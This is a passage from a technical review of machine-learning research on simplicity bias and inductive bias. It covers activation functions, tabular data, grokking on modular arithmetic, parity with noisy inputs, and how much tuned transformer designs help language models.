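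These networks also may not fit their training data. In the regression plots, training accuracy reaches only about 80% on MNIST, 60% on SVHN and 40% on CIFAR-10. If they don't fit it, the results are weak evidence about the choice among functions that fit equally well, because a better activation function may have just made the data easier to fit. The Fashion-MNIST check supports this explanation, since most of the improvement over ReLU didn't depend on optimizing for generalization. Accuracy was 53.1% with ReLU and 57.2% with the normal method, and it was still 56.7% when the outer loop minimized the loss on the training data instead of the validation data.

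### Why tables are different

In a table, each row is an example and each column is one property, such as a person's age or the day of the week. Neural networks have long performed poorly on such data. The usual choice is boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, each to a single column.

Neighbouring values in a column can have very different meanings. Sales may hardly change from Tuesday to Wednesday and then jump from Friday to Saturday. A decision tree can capture this jump with a single split between Friday and Saturday. If the day is plotted against a second column, such as temperature, the predicted sales change abruptly at a line perpendicular to the day axis. Such a boundary is called axis-aligned because it depends on only one column.

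A standard network begins by mixing all the columns into weighted sums, so the boundary of a single ReLU neuron is usually slanted. To copy the tree's boundary, the network needs weights near zero for the other columns and a very large weight for the day. Few of the network's possible weight settings meet these conditions.

Teney and colleagues compared methods on 16 real tabular datasets, each with two classes. Plain ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted trees. A tanh network with a tuned factor $\alpha$ inside the activation function, as in the modular-sum experiments, closed this gap on average, as did a network with a learned activation function. The methods' average accuracies were roughly between 70% and 80% and differed by a few percentage points.

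The best networks applied a separate learned curve to each column before mixing the columns. In the weekday example, such a curve can stay flat from Monday to Friday, jump, then stay flat again, so the rest of the network receives a value that already contains the jump. On the Electricity table, the ReLU network's output changed smoothly across the plots, while the network with a curve for each column produced sharp, axis-aligned boundaries much like those of the trees.

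This is a preference for a particular family of complex functions, and Mingard and colleagues' results suggest that a network needs such a preference. Parity also has sharp boundaries, but it depends on all its inputs at once, so curves for single columns wouldn't help much with it. The tanh result is better evidence for complexity itself, because a single factor controls it. However, the researchers tuned that factor separately for every table, and ReLU has no equivalent setting.

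The comparison did not otherwise favor the learned activation functions. The researchers chose the learning rate for ReLU and reused it for the learned functions. They also fixed the width at 256 neurons, although other widths would probably have improved the networks.

### A different best complexity for each table

For each table, the researchers plotted accuracy against total variation for many networks. On a dataset of credit card defaults, accuracy was highest at low complexity, and ReLU did quite well. On another credit dataset, the best networks were more complex and the gain over ReLU was larger. Other tables fell in between.

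Complexity matching predicts such a peak in accuracy. But the plots again include networks at different stages of training, and total variation rose steadily during training. A network that first learns useful patterns and then begins to overfit would produce the same rise and fall without any change of architecture. Stronger evidence for complexity matching is that the architectures with more complex functions did better on the tables where accuracy peaked at higher total variation.

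Teney and colleagues also tested whether the added complexity came from the architecture. They took networks trained on Electricity, changed their weights in random directions and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. The functions around the best network, which had a curve for each column, were much more complex than the trained one and more complex than those around the other networks. Complex functions therefore fill more of the nearby weight space in this architecture, and training had produced a comparatively simple one.

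Like the comparison on modular sums, this one didn't vary the amount of data, so it doesn't rule out the ladder account. But it shows that changing the architecture's preference can help on tables of these sizes without new data.

### Learning a prior from artificial tables

Training a network on artificial examples of the kind of problem it will face can also give it suitable preferences. TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a transformer trained on millions of synthetic tables. For a new table, it takes the labelled and unlabelled rows together as input and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without changing its weights. Its predictions approximate those of a Bayesian learner whose prior is the distribution that generated the synthetic tables.

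The original recipe generated tables from causal models, in which some quantities influence others, and favoured models with a simple structure. Hollmann and colleagues published a later version in *Nature* in 2025 that also used decision trees as building blocks. It outperformed tuned tree-based methods on average on tables with up to 10,000 rows.

TabPFN's recipe for generating tables favors simple causes, but the tables can still contain sudden jumps. A rule such as "add 10 if the day is later than Friday" is short, yet its output changes abruptly. It therefore fits a preference for short descriptions but not a preference for smooth functions, as did the alternating list of zeros and ones. ReLU's weakness on tables is evidence against smoothness as a general guide, but not against short descriptions.

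### Not all image tasks want the same thing

The image experiments with learned activation functions used small networks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) studied CLIP, a much larger model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. It used two versions based on ResNet, a convolutional design, and one based on a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them like words.

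To strengthen the ResNets' preference for simplicity, the researchers replaced ReLU with an activation function whose smoothness depends on a number $\beta$. The function is ReLU at $\beta = 1$ and gets smoother as $\beta$ decreases. In the transformer, they multiplied the scaling factors in layer normalization by a number $\gamma$. Values below 1 strengthen the preference for simplicity, and values above 1 weaken it. They then trained the models further on the task.

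The table shows the setting with the best average score and, in brackets, the gain over the original setting in percentage points:

| Task | ResNet-50, best β | ResNet-101, best β | Transformer, best γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets | 0.7 (+1.3) | 0.7 (+0.9) | 0.9 (+0.3) |
| iWildCam, photographs of wild animals | 0.9 (+1.7) | 0.9 (+3.6) | 1.1 (+1.5) |
| CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur or other damage | 0.8 (+1.6) | 0.8 (+1.5) | 1.0 (none) |
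| CIFAR-10 images altered to mislead the model | 1.0 (none) | 0.9 (+1.6) | 1.5 (+10.8) |

The last row shows accuracy under a standard attack that changes each pixel slightly, in whatever direction most increases the model's error. A strong preference for simplicity lowered accuracy here. ResNet-50 classified 41.2% of the altered images correctly with ReLU and 26.6% at $\beta = 0.7$, the best setting for the ordinary test sets. Chang and colleagues explain this with an earlier argument that resisting such attacks requires more complex boundaries between classes.

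CIFAR-10 and iWildCam may differ because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so most of their content is in coarse shapes, while iWildCam's animal photographs have more detail. The transformer initially had the strongest preference for simplicity, and it did best on iWildCam when the researchers weakened that preference. Complexity matching predicts this result for an architecture that initially prefers functions simpler than the target.

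But some of these differences are small enough to be noise. On animal photographs from new locations, the transformer scored 24.7 at the original setting and 26.6 at both $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 1.2$. If one level of complexity were best, scores should not improve in both directions from the original setting. The results for altered images are more convincing because the effects are larger.

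### What counts as a simple image classifier?

Chang and colleagues didn't rely on total variation, because it didn't reflect the changes they had made. In ResNet-50, their version of the measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 as $\beta$ fell from 1 to 0.6. They argue that a measure based on how much the output changes can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. This criticism applies only partly to Teney and colleagues' measure, which subtracts a straight line before adding up the changes in output. Chang and colleagues' formula omits that subtraction, so a steep linear function gets a high score.

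One measure of simplicity preference separates an image into coarse, medium and fine patterns. Researchers blend only the coarse patterns of one image into another and record how much the network's output changes, then do the same with the fine patterns. The measure is the ratio of these two sensitivities. In ResNet-50, it rose from 1.59 to 2.42 as the activation function was made smoother.

This ratio measures which parts of an image a model responds to, which isn't quite the same as the complexity of its function. A model could respond only to coarse shapes and still combine them in a complicated way. Chang and colleagues reason that using fine detail requires a function that varies rapidly, which is plausible for natural images. But their results show most directly that tasks differ in how much fine detail a model should use.

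### Rewarding simplicity during training

A third approach leaves the architecture alone and adds a penalty for complexity to the training loss. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, also start from the straight line between two data points. They fit the network's outputs along this line with a sum of polynomials,

$$P(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} c_k T_k(t)$$

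where $t$ runs from −1 to 1 and $T_k$ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree $k$. The first few are $1$, $t$, $2t^2 - 1$ and $4t^3 - 3t$. Their measure, the effective degree, is

$$\text{ED} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} k\,|c_k|$$

An output that rises evenly from 0 to 1 is $0.5 + 0.5t$, so its effective degree is 0.5. Adding $0.1\,T_3$ bends the line and raises the effective degree to 0.8. Dividing by the sum of all the $|c_k|$ removes the dependence on the output's scale. This normalized version has the same form as the polynomial complexity that Teney and colleagues measured in random networks.

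The measure has a simple gradient, so training can reduce it directly. Zhang and colleagues add $\lambda \times \text{ED}$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Their standard version evaluates four points on each line and uses polynomials up to degree three. For classification, they replace the outputs at the two ends with the correct labels. The penalty is then smallest when the outputs change linearly from one label to the other. Without this step, a network could lower the penalty by giving every image the same output.

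The penalty improved results on several kinds of task:

| Task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, basic training | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet, the same network, improved training | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Five unusual ImageNet test sets, CLIP transformer | 53.7 | 55.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, BERT | 70.3 | 71.1 |
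| Whether two sentences mean the same, BERT | 86.7 | 87.7 |

The gains for BERT, a 2018 language model, are small next to the variation between runs, which was nearly two percentage points on the first sentence task. The image results are firmer. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement remained when the researchers didn't insert the correct labels at the ends of the lines (accuracy was 90.0%), so the penalty did more than supply the labels a second time.

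The penalty's effect depended on which images the researchers used to measure simplicity. When they drew the lines between images of random noise instead of real photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.3%, no better than without the penalty. A network's behaviour on inputs unlike any real image seems to have little to do with how well it generalizes to real ones.

The two sets of experiments hardly overlap, so these gains need not contradict the results on tables. Zhang and colleagues tested no tables and no tasks where a network predicts class numbers. Their image networks were transformers, whose trained functions may have been more complex than the targets required. In that case, complexity matching also predicts that a penalty helps, up to a point. The researchers tuned $\lambda$ for new tasks, so they looked for a useful amount of simplicity rather than the maximum. The penalty did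 not help on image collages in which a simple pattern competes with a more reliable one.

When Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to video games, they exempted one part of each agent. Each agent had an actor, which chooses the next move, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The researchers penalized only the actor because expected reward can change abruptly, for example at the edge of a cliff, and they thought a preference for smooth functions might make the critic's estimates worse. After training on 500 levels of each game, penalized agents scored higher on unseen levels than unpenalized ones in three of the four games and learned faster in the fourth. The researchers did not report an experiment that penalized the critic as well.

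## What do arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks show?

On arithmetic tasks, researchers know the target function exactly and can test a network on every possible input. Many networks show grokking on these tasks, meaning that they fit the training examples early but predict new ones correctly only much later. Each account offers an explanation for this delay.

### A long delay

In the standard task, a network receives two whole numbers and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 97, the answer to 50 + 60 is 13, and there are 97² = 9,409 pairs of numbers. In the original experiment, Power and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on a random half of the pairs. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) repeats this experiment.

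In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on arithmetic modulo 113. According to their summary of the work, it fitted all its training examples after a few hundred steps but generalized only after about 100,000.

The delay depends on the amount of training data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 20% of the pairs because models generalize without the usual delay when they see a larger fraction. The threshold varies between set-ups, since models in the original set-up still showed a delay when trained on half the pairs. The effect of data fits the ladder account, because each additional pair makes a memorized solution longer while the rule for addition stays the same length.

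### An activation function that suits the task

Teney and colleagues (2025) proposed that grokking comes from a mismatch between the target function and the architecture's inductive bias. If so, a more suitable activation function should shorten the delay before the network generalizes. They searched for one using the same method they had used on image and tabular data.

The main example was addition modulo 27, with 80% of the 729 pairs used for training. The network had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and trained for up to 60,000 steps without weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. With the learned activation function, it reached high test accuracy about ten times sooner than with ReLU, and the delay almost disappeared. The learned functions looked like sine waves, and their frequency differed between versions of the task.

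The researchers also tested 22 operations on two inputs, including modular arithmetic and combinations of permutations. Networks using a single activation function learned on all 22 tasks averaged 61.5% test accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Functions each learned on a single task averaged 54.0% across the tasks. Much of the benefit therefore carried over from one task to another, although the shared function still left many tasks partly unsolved.

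Some networks with learned activation functions lost test accuracy as training continued, whereas ReLU networks that had generalized stayed accurate. Teney and colleagues could not explain this difference. It is difficult to reconcile with the matching account, because a network whose bias suits the target should be unlikely to move away from it.

The speed-up is also weaker evidence than it seems. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, replaced one table of weights in a small network with the product of two tables. This doesn't change which functions the network can compute, but the network grokked seven to eight times sooner. The same change made a transformer grok later. The way training adjusts the weights can therefore greatly change how soon a network groks, even when the activation function stays the same.

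### Why sine waves suit modular sums

Huang and Li (2025) proved in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that two sine neurons are enough to add any number of integers modulo $p$. One way is to treat the integers as positions on a clock. The first layer turns each integer $s$ into the angle $2\pi s/p$ and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 7 become 270° and 210°, which add up to 480°, the same direction as 120°, or 4 o'clock.

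Let $S$ be the ordinary sum. One neuron computes the sine of the total angle, and the other computes its cosine, which is a sine shifted by a quarter turn. The output layer then gives each possible answer $\ell$ the score

$$\cos\frac{2\pi S}{p}\cos\frac{2\pi \ell}{p} + \sin\frac{2\pi S}{p}\sin\frac{2\pi \ell}{p} = \cos\frac{2\pi (S-\ell)}{p}$$

The score is highest when $\ell$ is the remainder of $S$.

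A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms $b$ needs at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ neurons to add $m$ numbers modulo $p$. For 1,000 numbers modulo 10, that is 83 neurons. For the two-number sums in grokking experiments, the formula is negative, so it sets no minimum. ReLU networks can compute those sums once they have grokked, so their difficulty before then must be in finding the solution.

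In Huang and Li's experiments, sine networks needed fewer training examples than ReLU networks of the same size. The same was true in a small transformer, where sine also outperformed GELU. Huang and Li then trained networks on sums of between 2 and 19 numbers and tested them on sums of up to 811. With enough data, sine networks stayed nearly perfect on sums much longer than any in training, while the accuracy of ReLU networks fell to chance. The ReLU networks had also performed poorly on the lengths they trained on, so this does not cleanly compare networks that fit the same data.

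Flexibility alone doesn't explain sine's advantage. A single sine wave with an adjustable frequency can match any yes/no labels on suitably chosen whole numbers, so it could also memorize noise. Huang and Li's guarantees depend on inputs being whole numbers within a limited range.

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that the delay before generalization became much shorter or vanished when the architecture had less freedom and better reflected two properties of modular addition: the order of the numbers doesn't matter, and the results repeat. This supports the idea that matching the task's structure helps generalization, but not the idea that the network merely needed more complexity.

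### From memorization to a simpler solution

According to the simplicity explanation, the network first memorizes its examples and then moves to a simpler function that fits them equally well. For addition modulo 113, 20% of the pairs is about 2,554 examples. Each answer takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits, so a table of their answers takes about 17,400 bits. A program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder is far shorter, and its length doesn't grow with the number of examples.

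DeMoss and colleagues tested this explanation by tracking how far they could compress a network's weights during training. Weights contain a lot of random noise left over from initialization, which makes them hard to compress, so the researchers removed detail that the network didn't need:

1. Round the weights to a coarse grid, and replace large tables of weights with approximations that take fewer numbers to describe.
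2. Check that the training loss has changed by less than a chosen limit.
3. Compress the result with an ordinary file compressor and record the file size.
4. Repeat with different settings, and keep the smallest file that passes the check.

The file size is an upper limit on the network's complexity, and this procedure produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than direct compression did. The networks were transformers with one or two layers that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication or division modulo 113.

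Complexity rose during memorization and fell as the networks generalized, both in networks trained with weight decay and in those trained with a stronger set of penalties that the researchers designed. Networks trained without any penalty stayed complex and never generalized. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also found that complexity measures fell together as networks grokked.

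The measurements are still far above the length of the addition rule. Even the smallest files were too large for a standard formula to guarantee any generalization. When DeMoss and colleagues rounded the weights without the other approximation, they could no longer see the rise and fall in networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction.

These results support the ladder account's prediction about where training ends but are hard to reconcile with its strict form. If simple functions filled nearly all of the suitable weight space and training picked from it at random, networks would rarely memorize first, and they wouldn't stay at a memorized solution until a penalty moved them. In these transformers, at least part of the preference for simplicity came from the penalty.

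Other networks grok without weight decay. Mehendale and Chopra trained a network with one hidden layer to minimize squared error, and it grokked after about 12,700 steps without weight decay and about 13,400 with the strongest weight decay in that comparison. The ReLU networks that grokked in Teney and colleagues' experiments also had no weight decay.

### Compression follows generalization

DeMoss and colleagues call the fall in complexity the central mechanism behind grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether a related kind of compression causes generalization or follows it. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions a table of weights uses. A table with a lower effective rank takes fewer numbers to describe.

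Thirty transformers were trained on addition modulo 97 with 30% of the pairs. All of them memorized the examples within 250 steps, and 29 later reached 95% test accuracy, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. In the weights tracked most closely, effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95%. The fall began earlier, but in 28 of the 29 networks it began after test accuracy had started to rise. Networks that grokked lost about 60% of their effective rank in these weights, compared with 15% to 23% for networks that only memorized.

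If low rank caused grokking, imposing it from the start should make grokking happen sooner. Mehendale and Chopra capped the same weights at 32 directions, more than twice as many as the final solution needed. The capped networks took 14,350 steps on average to grok, compared with 14,100 for similarly built networks without a cap. Tighter caps delayed grokking or made it less reliable. Capping the table that turns each number into a list of internal values prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs. They conclude that compression is a sign of grokking, not its cause.

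This counts against the mechanism that DeMoss and colleagues proposed, but it isn't conclusive, because rank is only one part of a network's complexity and capping it may make good solutions harder to reach. The ladder account also requires only that the later solution be simpler than the memorized one, not that compression come first. Both sets of measurements show that the later solution is simpler.

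### How both explanations can hold

The two explanations of grokking are compatible because they address different parts of it. The simplicity explanation addresses why the network's second solution generalizes better than its first, and the mismatch explanation addresses why the network takes so long to find that solution. A ReLU network has to approximate a wave with many straight pieces, whereas two sine neurons produce it directly.

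A suitable activation function may also make the general solution simpler by DeMoss and colleagues' measure, because the weights need to encode less information. (Whether a repeating function counts as simple depends on the measure.) If so, sine networks should reach a small compressed size sooner than ReLU networks on the same task. Neither study tests this prediction, because DeMoss and colleagues did not compare activation functions and Teney and colleagues did not compress their networks.

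### Transformers tuned to one task

The 2025 experiments used small networks with one hidden layer. In July 2026, Teney and colleagues extended the approach to transformers. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a sequence, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. They replaced the GELU in the feed-forward layers with an adjustable curve. They also replaced softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions, with a formula containing another adjustable curve.

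In the method's first stage, eight transformers with different random weights train together, sharing the same curves. As in the 2025 search, held-out data adjust the curves and the rest adjust the weights. In the second stage, the curves stay fixed and a new transformer trains from scratch on the same task or a different one.

The eight tasks were memorizing a table, checking whether parentheses balance, modular addition, finding an item in a list, adding four-digit numbers, adding them with the digits reversed, copying a sequence, and nested arithmetic such as (2 − (6 − 1)) × 3 modulo 7. The modular addition task used 95% of the pairs for training, so it was not a test of grokking. Weight decay worsened results on all eight tasks.

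Tuned transformers learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster than the standard one, even though the standard transformer used its highest stable learning rate. On some tasks, the standard transformer's results varied widely with its random starting weights, and tuning removed most of this variation. Most of the benefit came from the curve in the feed-forward layers.

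The nested arithmetic results are better evidence about generalization than the speed-ups are. The standard transformer fitted its training data perfectly but made mistakes on new examples, and the tuned transformer corrected this. As on the modular-sum classification test, a different architecture generalized better from the same data. More examples might also have helped the standard transformer.

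Copying was harder for the transformers, which trained on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols and then had to copy sequences of 16 to 20. A standard transformer failed completely on lengths it hadn't seen. ALiBi, an existing technique that makes attention weaker for more distant symbols, helped with slightly longer sequences. Tuned curves improved on ALiBi but did not solve the problem, and they had an advantage because the researchers adjusted them on sequences of up to 15 symbols.

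When the researchers trained each tuned architecture on the other tasks, it often did worse than the standard transformer. Benefits carried over mainly between closely related tasks, such as the two versions of four-digit addition. The researchers compared accuracy after a fixed number of training steps, from 150 to 3,000 depending on the task, so a low score can result from slow learning as well as poor generalization.

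Benefits transferred much more widely among the 22 tasks in the 2025 study than among the transformer tasks. The 22 tasks all combined two inputs into one output, whereas the transformer tasks ranged from arithmetic to copying. A single level of complexity can't capture such differences in structure. On text and code, the tuned architectures transferred better, but their gains were smaller.

### When noise makes a simpler function look right

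Parity is addition modulo 2, and researchers often use it to test how networks handle a target that changes whenever a single input bit flips. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied parity and other Boolean functions with noisy inputs. They computed each label from a clean string of zeros and ones, then flipped some of the bits before showing the string to the network. After training on these noisy strings, the network had to predict labels for clean ones.

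Noise can make a wrong function the best predictor. Suppose the target is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, and each bit has a 30% chance of being flipped. If the network receives 111, the original string was also 111 with probability $0.7^3$, or 34%. The best prediction is therefore 0 for every string, which is wrong for clean 111s. Parity is an exception, because with the same noise the parity of the three noisy bits is still correct 53% of the time, and no other prediction does better.

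Peters and colleagues measured complexity by sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity. They did well on parity and on most majority votes among an odd number of bits, where the right function is also the best predictor on noisy data. On majority votes with 2,000 examples, the typical transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs (an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time) even at modest noise levels.

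On 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits, transformers usually failed to learn the target, even though they predicted noisy data almost as well as possible. This result alone doesn't prove that a preference for simplicity caused the failures, because the simpler functions also predicted the noisy data better. The researchers then constructed a target for which a much less sensitive function was almost as accurate on noisy data, and transformers learned the less sensitive function. When the researchers added a reward for sensitivity to the training loss, transformers could learn the target, but only if the reward was about the right strength.

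Here a preference for simplicity directly prevents a network from learning the right function. The ladder account's usual remedy of more data doesn't help, because more noisy examples will never favour the target over its simpler rival. But the example is artificial, since it needs a lot of noise in training and clean data in testing. The LSTMs, which have a weaker preference for simplicity, also failed, because they overfitted.

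### More data and longer training on parity

Paren's comparison of transformers with fully connected networks built on this work. With 16 bits and correct labels, both kinds of network learned the parity of the hidden half of the bits perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. Both could have memorized those examples instead, so they favoured a short rule even though flipping any relevant bit changes its output.

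With 18 bits, the transformer's results depended on how long it trained. The table gives its accuracy in percent, first with 10,000 training steps and then with 1.25 steps per training example:

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training | 10,000 steps: test | Scaled steps: training | Scaled steps: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
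| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

When trained for 10,000 steps on 2,400 examples, the transformer memorized them. With 80,000 examples, it learned nothing in 10,000 steps but learned the rule perfectly in 100,000. The two schedules are identical for 8,000 examples, so the differences in that row show roughly how much results vary by chance.

The last row supports the ladder account, since more data and longer training solved the task without a change of architecture. Architecture still greatly affected how much data and training were needed. Fully connected networks reliably learned 22-bit parity from 80,000 examples in 10,000 steps. The transformer, with three times as many examples and 300,000 steps, reached only 77.1% accuracy on its training data and 70.2% on new strings, so slow optimization was again part of the problem.

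## Do language models need more than a preference for simplicity?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, even though transformers struggle with parity. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it does this well because its preference for simple functions suits text, that preference should be visible before training, and changing it should bring little benefit.

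### What untrained models write

Language models often repeat themselves even before training, so this tendency doesn't come only from repetition in their training text. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They had GPT-2 networks (transformers of a design that OpenAI released in 2019) with random weights generate sequences of ten symbols, each one of two possible symbols. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Only two of the 1,024 possible sequences have complexity 1, but the random networks generated simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones. GPT-2 with trained weights preferred simple sequences even more strongly.

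In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 longer sequences with GPT-2. For each one, they drew new random weights, gave the model one random token and generated 100 more, always taking the most probable next token. They measured each sequence's Lempel-Ziv complexity by dictionary size, as they had for simpler networks. In a common version of the algorithm, one token repeated 100 times produces 13 dictionary entries, compared with 100 entries for 100 different tokens.

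The standard design, with GELU and 12 layers, generated fairly simple sequences. Replacing GELU with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex. Larger scaling factors in layer normalization also raised complexity, and extra depth magnified the differences between activation functions. The researchers had seen largely the same effects in simpler networks.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) offer a likely mechanism in *Transformers Are Born Biased*. They gave transformers with random weights thousands of random sequences and recorded the most probable next token for each. A GPT-2 design with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, for up to 10.2% of the inputs. The token predicted most often varied with the random weights.

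The cause is mainly the activation function. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its outputs for two unrelated inputs are somewhat similar. Li and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated lists of numbers and 1 for lists that point in the same direction. In a simplified network, one ReLU layer raised the similarity of unrelated inputs from 0 to 0.31, and a second raised it to 0.49. Replacing the second ReLU layer with an attention layer that averages over 128 positions gave a similarity of 0.98, because averaging cancels what differs between tokens and keeps what they share. With tanh, which treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, the similarity stayed at zero. This fits the finding that tanh makes sequences more complex.

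It also suggests that these sequences are simple because the network gives nearly the same answer to every input. Such repetition is weak evidence about which of the functions that fit real text the network would learn. The effect was also almost absent in a small network based on Meta's language model LLaMA-2, where the top token never exceeded 0.09%. LLaMA's feed-forward layers multiply the activation by a second sum that is as often negative as positive, which may cancel the effect. Since models of this design do well on text, a strong initial preference for a few tokens doesn't seem necessary.

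Goldblum and colleagues tested a richer kind of simplicity in GPT-3, a trained model with up to 175 billion weights. They generated number sequences from formulas such as $(2 + i) \times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, ... The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the sequence's shortest formula. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences a higher probability than smaller versions did. However, this preference may come from the training text, since the test on random networks did not include formulas like these.

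A preference for simple patterns also appears during training. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that transformers learning algorithmic tasks go through an early phase of repetitive output. On one task whose data had almost no repetition, the outputs didn't become much more repetitive, but they became far less varied than the data. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained on natural language first learn patterns that involve few tokens at once. They keep learning patterns that involve more tokens after progress on the simpler ones levels off.

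### One learner for every kind of data

Goldblum and colleagues use the preference for simplicity to argue against designing a separate architecture for each problem. The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out a shared architecture, because they average over all possible datasets, nearly all of which look like noise, while real datasets are highly compressible. If networks also favour compressible functions, one architecture can learn many kinds of data.

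As evidence, they turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into an image with one pixel per column, then trained a small convolutional network to predict the labels. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation, so the assumptions about images built into the network's design didn't help, but it still generalized well. An upper bound on its test error, calculated from how far they could compress the trained network, came close to the actual error.

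The learner they recommend can represent complex functions but prefers simple ones. One example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the square of its degree. It did about as well as, or better than, a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce and a high-degree one when data were plentiful. This is close to the ladder account, since the learner moves to more complex functions only when the data require it.

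These results show that one learner can do reasonably well on many problems, but not that it does as well as a learner with a bias suited to each problem. On tabular data, Teney and colleagues found that a suitable bias often helps. Goldblum and colleagues also calculated that choosing an architecture to suit the data carries little risk of overfitting. If someone tries 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples and keeps the best, there is a more than 99% chance that its error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its validation error. Goldblum and colleagues suggest building this choice into a single automatic learner, which would be general but would still use different architectures for different datasets.

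### Tuning a transformer for text and code

The 2026 transformer study by Teney and colleagues tested how much a tailored architecture helps with language. They used the same two-stage method as on the algorithmic tasks, with learned curves in place of GELU and softmax. The datasets were TinyStories (simple children's stories written by a language model), Shakespeare, Wikipedia, and computer code in Java and Python. The table shows how many percentage points the best tuned design gained over the standard transformer in predicting the next token of TinyStories:

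| Layers | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +2.4 |

Most of the gains are under one point, and they were larger early in training than at the end. The two large gains are hard to interpret because the standard transformer may have been poorly tuned at a width of 1,024. The training settings that Teney and colleagues list for language are for a width of 512.

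A two-layer transformer with a width of 256 predicted 59.9% of tokens correctly with no activation function in its feed-forward layers, 63.7% with GELU, and 64.3% with the learned curve. The learned curve's improvement over GELU was therefore about a sixth of GELU's improvement over having no activation function.

Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard transformer is close to, but not quite at, a local optimum for language, meaning a design that no small change improves. Their search for a new attention function barely moved when it started from an exact copy of softmax, which suggests that softmax is nearly as good as anything similar to it. Their search for an activation function started from GELU and stopped at a similar curve that worked slightly better. A search that started from zero found an even better function, shaped like a short ripple. Making this ripple more symmetrical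 almost always worsened the results, so its irregularities seem to matter.

The gains were larger on code than on natural language, relative to the benefit of having GELU at all. Teney and colleagues suggest that code has more of the strict structure found in algorithmic tasks. The gains were also slightly clearer when tokens were single characters rather than parts of words.

A design tuned on one dataset gave nearly the same results on the others, whereas designs for algorithmic tasks had often failed on other tasks. Text and code may need similar biases, or the exact curve may have little effect on these datasets, in which case good transfer would be weaker evidence of what the data require. The experiment also doesn't settle whether language needs more complexity. Its results cover accuracy and perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token), and a tuned curve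 can improve both for reasons unrelated to complexity.

### Do the gains last in larger models?

Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their models are tiny by current standards and that differences between architectures may vanish with more data. They argue that such differences still matter, because a better bias lets a model learn more from the same amount of data. In response to reviewers, they also tested larger models on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages. They learned one activation function in a two-layer network of width 256 and reused it in all the larger ones. The table gives the loss on held-out text, where lower is better, averaged over three runs:

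| Layers | Weights (millions) | No activation function | ReLU | GELU | Learned curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 4.21 | 4.01 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 105 | 4.05 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.82 |
| 8 | 133 | 3.94 | 3.78 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 148 | 3.91 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| 12 | 162 | 3.89 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.68 |

At 12 layers, the learned curve lowered the loss by 0.04, or about 4% lower perplexity. The gain over ReLU didn't clearly shrink between 4 and 12 layers. GELU's results are less regular, since it did better with 8 layers than with 10. Differences of a few hundredths may partly be noise.

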